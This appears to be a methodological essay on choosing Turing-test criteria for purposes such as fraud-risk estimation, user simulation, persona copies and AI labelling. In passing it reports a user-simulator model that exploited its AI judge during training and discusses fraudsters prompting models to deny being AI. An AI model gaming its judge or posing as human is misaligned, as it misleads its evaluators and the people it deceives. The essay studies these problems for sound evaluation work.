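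In a side-by-side test, Giunti's divisor contains no error, so the experimenter can simply divide by it. Dividing by the human witnesses' rate would also be safe if the experimenter converted each end of the machine's interval separately.

### What to preregister and report

Researchers should publish their plan before collecting data. It should state whether the criterion has a maximum as well as a minimum, the margin and the reason for it, and how undecided verdicts count. It should also fix the model, the prompt, the source of interrogators, how many verdicts each interrogator may give, and the rules for excluding games.

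The plan needs a fixed number of games or a stopping rule that the analysis accounts for. An experimenter who checks the score after every ten games and stops when it looks like a tie will find ties too often. In the public test, Jones and Bergen used a program that gave more games to the prompts that were doing well. This was an efficient way to search for a good prompt, but it left some weaker prompts with about 20 games each, too few for a reliable score.

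Experimenters should use separate data to choose a model and prompt and to test them. If an experimenter tries 35 combinations of model and prompt, each with a true pass rate at the lower limit, a non-inferiority test at the 5% level will wrongly pass at least one of them about 83% of the time. Jones and Bergen avoided this by collecting new games after the exploratory study in which they chose the persona. A study that tests several machines should also correct for the number of tests. In the 15-minute experiment, this correction raised the p-value for GPT-5's lead over people from 0.023 to 0.05.

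The results should include wins and losses for each machine and each group of interrogators, with intervals as well as p-values. For an equivalence test, *SCOOTER* recommends reporting the p-values at both limits. A one-at-a-time study should give the same details for its human witnesses. Any study with repeat interrogators should publish the verdicts by person, so that others can measure how similar each interrogator's verdicts are.

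Raw counts also let readers check the calculations. Jones and Bergen report a one-sided p-value of 0.08 for LLaMa's score against the students, but its 49 wins and 59 losses give a p-value of about 0.17. The score isn't significantly below 50% by either figure.

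## Which criterion suits which purpose?

A machine that scores 50% in a side-by-side test would suit a company that needs simulated customers to try out its software, but it would worry a bank that wants to protect its customers from fraud. The bank needs a test in which people judge the machine on its own, because that is how its customers will meet it, and a machine that scores well below 50% side by side could still defraud many of them.

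### Estimating the risk of impersonation

People who get a message from a stranger online usually have nobody to compare the stranger with. A one-at-a-time test matches that situation better than a side-by-side one, and the main figure to measure is the machine's pass rate. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 fooled more than half of the interrogators who questioned it without a human for comparison. It would probably have failed a side-by-side test, and that failure could have reassured people who had good reason to worry.

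No pass mark is useful for assessing the risk of fraud, because neither 50% nor the human baseline marks the point at which a machine becomes dangerous. A fraudster can send the same opening message to 10,000 people, and a program that fools only 7% of them still fools 700. The experimenter should report the rate at which the program fools people and the upper end of its confidence interval, because underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it.

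The rate should come from the best prompt, since a fraudster will look for it too. An average over many prompts would suit only a fraudster who picks prompts at random. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model with no prompt would fail by admitting that it is an AI. That gives the public little protection, because a fraudster can tell the model not to admit it.

The human baseline is still worth measuring because it shows how often interrogators mistake real people for machines. As interrogators become more suspicious, they catch more machines but also make this mistake more often. A campaign telling the public to trust nobody online could likewise prevent some frauds but leave many honest strangers unable to convince anyone that they are real.

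Even a well-designed test probably understates the danger of deception, because its interrogators are trying to detect a machine. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in everyday conversation, people tend to believe that others are who they say they are.

### Spoken conversation

Fraudsters also use the telephone. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a speaker and answer aloud. Volunteers recorded conversations with the systems, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long. In an online game, 397 players listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human or machine, giving 2,968 verdicts in all.

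Li and colleagues adopted the 50% mark from Jones and Bergen, reasoning that a higher score would mean that listeners could not tell the system from a human. Players called the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, so all nine failed. But because the players judged one recording at a time, the right mark is how often they recognised real people as human, which was 87% in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems fail by this standard too, but the 50% mark makes the best one look much closer to passing. Its 31% is 0.62 of the 50% mark but only 0.36 of the English baseline, or 0.44 of the Chinese one.

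The researchers also had text-to-speech programs read out scripted dialogues. Players took these programs for human about 36% of the time, compared with an average of 16% for the systems that had to hold a conversation. The scripted result is the relevant one for judging whether a fraudster's recorded message would pass as human.

Li and colleagues edited their material in ways that helped the machines. They removed conversations in which a system revealed that it was a machine, evened out the pauses, and dropped many of the human dialogues with interruptions because most of the systems can't interrupt. Removing the revealing conversations suits a study of impersonation, since a fraudster would also prevent the system from revealing itself. The other two edits make the result less informative about a live call, where awkward timing could give the machine away.

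Players most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, while those least familiar were right 64% of the time. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect like this in text, so it is unclear whether experience helps people detect AI in general or mainly helps them detect synthetic voices.

A separate set of ratings on 18 qualities showed what a developer would need to fix. The systems came close to people on logic and memory, but their rhythm was too regular, they rarely hesitated, and they were too quick to agree, apologise and say thank you.

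### Simulated users

Developers use language models to simulate customers because tests with real customers are slow and expensive. A simulated customer should behave like a real one, so seeming more human than real customers is as much an error as seeming less human. The suitable criterion is an equivalence test with upper and lower limits around 50%, in which judges compare a simulated reply with a real customer's reply in the same situation. A simulator that judges chose as the human over real customers 73% of the time would pass a criterion with only a minimum, such as Giunti's.

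*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this concern in training. A language model judge compared each simulated reply with the real user's and gave a score from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply clearly is). The simulator was trained on a reward based on this score. The researchers capped the reward at a score of 5 because they did not want a simulator that seemed much more human than real people, and their model had exploited the judge in this way in early experiments.

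The cap still leaves some incentive to overshoot, because a score of 4 (a tie) earns a reward of 0.50 and a score of 5 earns 0.67. The simulator therefore does best by seeming slightly more human than the real user, whereas a reward for indistinguishability would be highest at 4.

Wang and colleagues then recruited 360 people to pick the real user's reply from a pair. For replies to chatbots, people picked the new simulator's reply over the real user's 57% of the time. An earlier version, trained only to copy examples of real replies, scored 49%. Wang and colleagues treat the higher score as better, although by the reasoning behind their own cap, the earlier version is the more faithful stand-in. On a further set of conversations, however, an AI judge put the new simulator closer to a tie, scoring it at 3.86 and the earlier version at 3.27.

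*TRACER* and *SWE-Together* also used 50% as the pass mark. In both, annotators saw a real user's conversation beside a simulated one. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators identified the real user in over 98% of cases when an ordinary language model simulated the other user, but in 49.5% when a specially trained simulator did. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding assistants, reports that annotators took its simulated programmers for real ones 46% of the time. Because the confidence interval includes 50%, it concludes that the two are generally indistinguishable.

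That conclusion rests on failing to find a difference, which doesn't show that there is none. The table instead uses an equivalence test, with intervals calculated from the published figures. The *TRACER* interval assumes that each of the 500 sessions produced one independent verdict.

| Simulator | Pass rate | 90% interval | Within 10 points of 50%? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TRACER* | 50.5% | 47% to 54% | Yes | Yes |
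| *SWE-Together* | 46% | 41% to 51% | Yes | Not shown |
| Wang and colleagues, chat | 57% | 53% to 61% | Not shown | Not shown |
| Wang and colleagues, Reddit comments | 50% | 46% to 54% | Yes | Yes |

The *SWE-Together* result is less reliable than it looks, because all 312 verdicts came from only four annotators. The Reddit result may partly reflect the task's difficulty, since Wang and colleagues found that people had more trouble judging Reddit comments than chat.

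Simulated customers can score a perfect 50% and still lack the variety that stand-ins for real customers need. Suppose one real customer in five argues with a company's assistant and the simulated customers never do. A judge who sees one pair at a time may find the patient simulated customer just as believable as the real one, but a company that tests its assistant only on patient customers won't learn how it responds to angry ones.

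Simulators do seem to have this fault. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users varied less and cooperated more than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, which can change how often the software succeeds. As evaluators, many of the models also gave higher ratings than people did. Developers therefore need to compare the two groups as well as individual conversations, including how much the members of each group vary and how often the software succeeds with them.

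### Copies of one person

A copy of a particular person has to resemble that person, and strangers can't judge whether it does. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with ten years of private messages from one volunteer. They used five methods to answer 60 questions in the volunteer's style. Half the questions were everyday chat and half were about personal opinions. Judges ranked the five imitations and the real answer by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. The main score was the selection rate, the share of rankings in which an answer came first.

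Five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer preferred one imitation's answers to the real ones. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answers first more often than those of any imitation. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few judges and only one person was imitated, but the results suggest that strangers can accept an imitation that friends would reject.

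With six answers to rank, guessing would give each a selection rate of about 17%, so the 50% mark does not apply. The rate also depends on how many imitations there are and how similar they are. If two methods produce nearly the same answer, they may split the first places that one of them would have won alone. Comparing each imitation directly with the real answer avoids this problem, and Guo and colleagues' rankings contain the information needed to do this.

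### The Personal Imitation Game

In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, all the human players know one another. The interrogator shares a chat room for up to ten minutes with the target, who chats normally, and an impersonator, who pretends to be the target. The researchers set a topic for each round, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that nobody could identify the target by asking about personal facts such as last year's birthday present.

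The first games had only human players. Ten groups of three friends played a total of 30 rounds for small cash prizes, and interrogators identified the target in 17 rounds (57%). The human impersonators won the other 43%, which is compatible with guessing.

The researchers then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build a system that impersonated the paper's lead author. Before each reply, it searched an archive of 434,085 messages from the author's conversations for relevant passages. The prompt also contained his scores on a personality test, notes on his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. The system paused before answering and typed at human speed.

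Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues, who had known him for 2 to 13 years, took part in pairs without knowing that an AI was playing. In the first round, the system took the author's place, one friend tried to impersonate him and the other was the interrogator. The second round had only human players, to keep up the deception. In the third, each friend separately questioned the author and the system.

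| Contest | Result | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| System against a friend posing as the author | Interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds | 40% to 89% | 0.34 |
| System against the author | Interrogators chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds | 43% to 82% | 0.26 |

Neither result is distinguishable from chance. Wellyanto and colleagues also separate three claims that readers could easily confuse: that the system beats a human impersonator, that it beats the author, and that nobody can tell it from the author. Their results are too imprecise to establish any of the three.

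Including human impersonators restores Turing's comparison between a machine and a human impostor, so the experiment provides both rates required by Copeland's rule. Interrogators were right in 65% of 20 rounds against the system and 57% of 30 rounds against the human impersonators. The system did slightly worse, but with so few rounds, the gap of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance.

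The game also avoids the mismatch between the two tasks in Copeland's rule, because the person and the machine both have to imitate an individual. This meets Sterrett's demand that both must pretend. The baseline would be better still if the human players had imitated the same man as the system did, instead of one another.

The contest between the system and a friend goes beyond anything Turing described, because both players imitate an absent target. It directly measures which of them is the better impostor, but the interrogator has to choose one even if neither is convincing. Seven wins out of ten could therefore mean that the system imitated the target well or that the friends did so badly.

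The order of the rounds makes the two contests hard to compare. By the third round, all participants had read the system's messages, and half had spent a round impersonating the author. The author also had to keep up two conversations at once, which may have made him less like himself.

Several interrogators thought the system overdid its imitation. They mentioned too many emojis, the same greeting three times in one format, and a favorite phrase that the author normally saves for the end of a conversation. One was suspicious because the system ignored an insult that the author would have answered. A stranger might have found all these messages human, so a general Turing test could have missed the faults.

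### Tracking progress across tasks

A pass mark is less useful for tracking progress once the leading models reach it. GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 have both passed side-by-side tests, but this doesn't show which model is more convincing or whether the next model is an improvement. A graded score that means the same thing in every task makes progress easier to track.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues used such a score for six tasks in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most tests, the judge saw a single answer or a finished conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

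Their score, imitation detectability, averages how often judges recognise human answers as human and how often they recognise machine answers as machine-made. It is 1 if judges are always right and 0.5 if they can't tell the difference. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, an earlier manuscript of the study, contains the detailed results, and some of the scores below are calculated from its percentages.

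| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Detectability, human judges | Detectability, trained AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 67% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 0.53 | Better than human judges |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Naming an image's main color | 55% | 61% | 0.58 | Worse than human judges |
| Naming objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
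| Predicting eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

In the conversation task, judges recognised 47% of machine contributions and called the other 53% human. With the human baseline of 66%, this gives a d' of about 0.34, the same as for GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment. The match is partly a coincidence, because the judges here only read conversations and the figure combines several models.

The score has three weaknesses that matter for tracking progress:

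- Judges who call everything human would also produce 0.5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that their judges did not behave that way and usually spotted answers that the researchers had deliberately spoiled.
- They describe a perfect imitator as one for which both shares are 0.5, but this isn't necessary. If judges recognise people 66% of the time, they will also call a perfect imitator human 66% of the time and recognise it as a machine 34% of the time. Only the average has to be 0.5.
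- A machine can score below 0.5 by seeming more human than people do. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.44 for naming objects, which means that judges called its answers human about 12 percentage points more often than they did people's. An average over tasks could hide this, because a score of 0.56 elsewhere would cancel it out.

The test format affected the results far more than most changes of model. When judges could question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo live, side by side, they were right every time, partly because the model sometimes refused a question on the grounds that it was an AI. Judges were no longer always right when the model was Meta's LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled. A graph that placed the live result after the transcript results would wrongly suggest a sharp drop in human-likeness.

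Anyone tracking progress therefore has to keep the format, instructions and source of judges the same. Judges' expectations will still change as they get used to new models. Experimenters can check for this by including fresh human witnesses and an old program with fixed rules, such as ELIZA, in every round. If ELIZA's score moves by more than chance would explain, the judges or the conditions have changed.

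### What AI judges add

AI judges could keep a scale useful after people can no longer tell machines from humans. Most of the AI judges in Zhang and colleagues' study were simple statistical classifiers trained on labelled examples. In the conversation task, these classifiers did better than people even though they saw only one sentence at a time. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for human judges to detect and the easiest for the classifiers, so the two kinds of judge were responding to different cues.

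Much of the classifiers' advantage came from training. When trained on only as many examples as people had received in a feedback session, they did worse than people at recognising image descriptions, about equally well in conversation, and better in three other tasks. They also did slightly worse than people in conversation when the sentences came from systems that were not in their training data. This is a serious limitation because new models appear constantly.

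Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in speech. Nine general-purpose AI models judged recordings correctly 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. GPT-4o's audio version correctly identified 96% of the human conversations but only 27% of those with a speech-to-speech system, because it labelled most recordings human. A model the researchers trained for the task was right 96% of the time.

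A progress report could usefully include both trained detectors and human judges, but it should not switch from one to the other partway through. Neither measures whether a machine is getting better at its task. Among the image-description systems, GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of quality, but BLIP was better at passing for human.

Some researchers would give up imitation as a measure of progress. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, reports on an article in *Science* that calls for a different approach to evaluating AI. The article objects that the Turing test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences discussion of advanced AI, long after most researchers stopped using the test as a formal benchmark.

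### Assistants that people should recognise

A customer who asks a company's chatbot for help should know that it is a chatbot. As few users as possible should take it for a person, so the criterion should be a maximum, for example 1% of users. The usual pass marks would be useless for this purpose. A chatbot that convinced 40% of its users that it was human would fail a Turing test with a 50% pass mark, and the company could mistake that failure for proof that it was not deceiving anyone.

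The company should test the assistant in the form customers use, with its normal prompt and any label that says it is an AI. Most Turing tests remove such signs. Li and colleagues discarded conversations in which a system identified itself, and Zhang and colleagues switched off safeguards that had revealed a model to be an AI. The resulting scores measure how well a system can pass as human without these signs, and may greatly overstate how often a labelled assistant misleads people.

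It takes many conversations to establish that the rate is low. If none of 100 users takes the assistant for a person, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that it is below 1%, the company would need about 300 users in a row not to be fooled.

It also has to find out what users believed without suggesting the answer to them. At the end of the Personal Imitation Game, the researchers asked the 20 participants whether any player might have been an AI, and six said they had suspected it. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. Wellyanto and colleagues also note that they had no matching figure from the all-human round to show how often people suspect an AI when there isn't one. A company could get that figure by asking the same question of customers who had talked to human staff.

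An assistant that is clearly labelled as an AI can write exactly like a person without misleading anyone, so a high score in a blind test is a defect only when the reader doesn't see the label. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and send a user's Apple messages. The user knows that an AI is involved, but the recipient may not, so a test should include people who receive such messages.

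Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that the small oddities that let close friends detect their system may naturally limit secret impersonation. This limit is weak, since seven of the 20 friends picked the system over the man himself, and 14 reported no suspicion that an AI had been involved.

### Matching criteria to purposes

| Purpose | Format | Criterion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the risk of impersonation | One at a time, with the best available prompt and a human baseline | The pass rate and its upper confidence limit, with no pass mark | Interrogators who expect a machine are probably harder to fool than the public |
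| Simulating users | Side by side with real users in the same situation | Equivalence to 50%, with a limit on both sides | Comparing single pairs can't show that the simulated users are too alike |
| Copying one person | Side by side with that person, judged by people who know them | Equivalence to 50%, and a comparison with human impersonators | Few people are qualified to judge, so experiments are small |
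| Tracking progress | The same format, instructions and source of judges every time | A graded score that shows overshooting, such as d' or imitation detectability | Judges' expectations change along with the machines |
| Making assistants recognisable | One at a time, with ordinary users and the normal prompt and label | A maximum pass rate | Asking users what they were talking to can make them suspicious |
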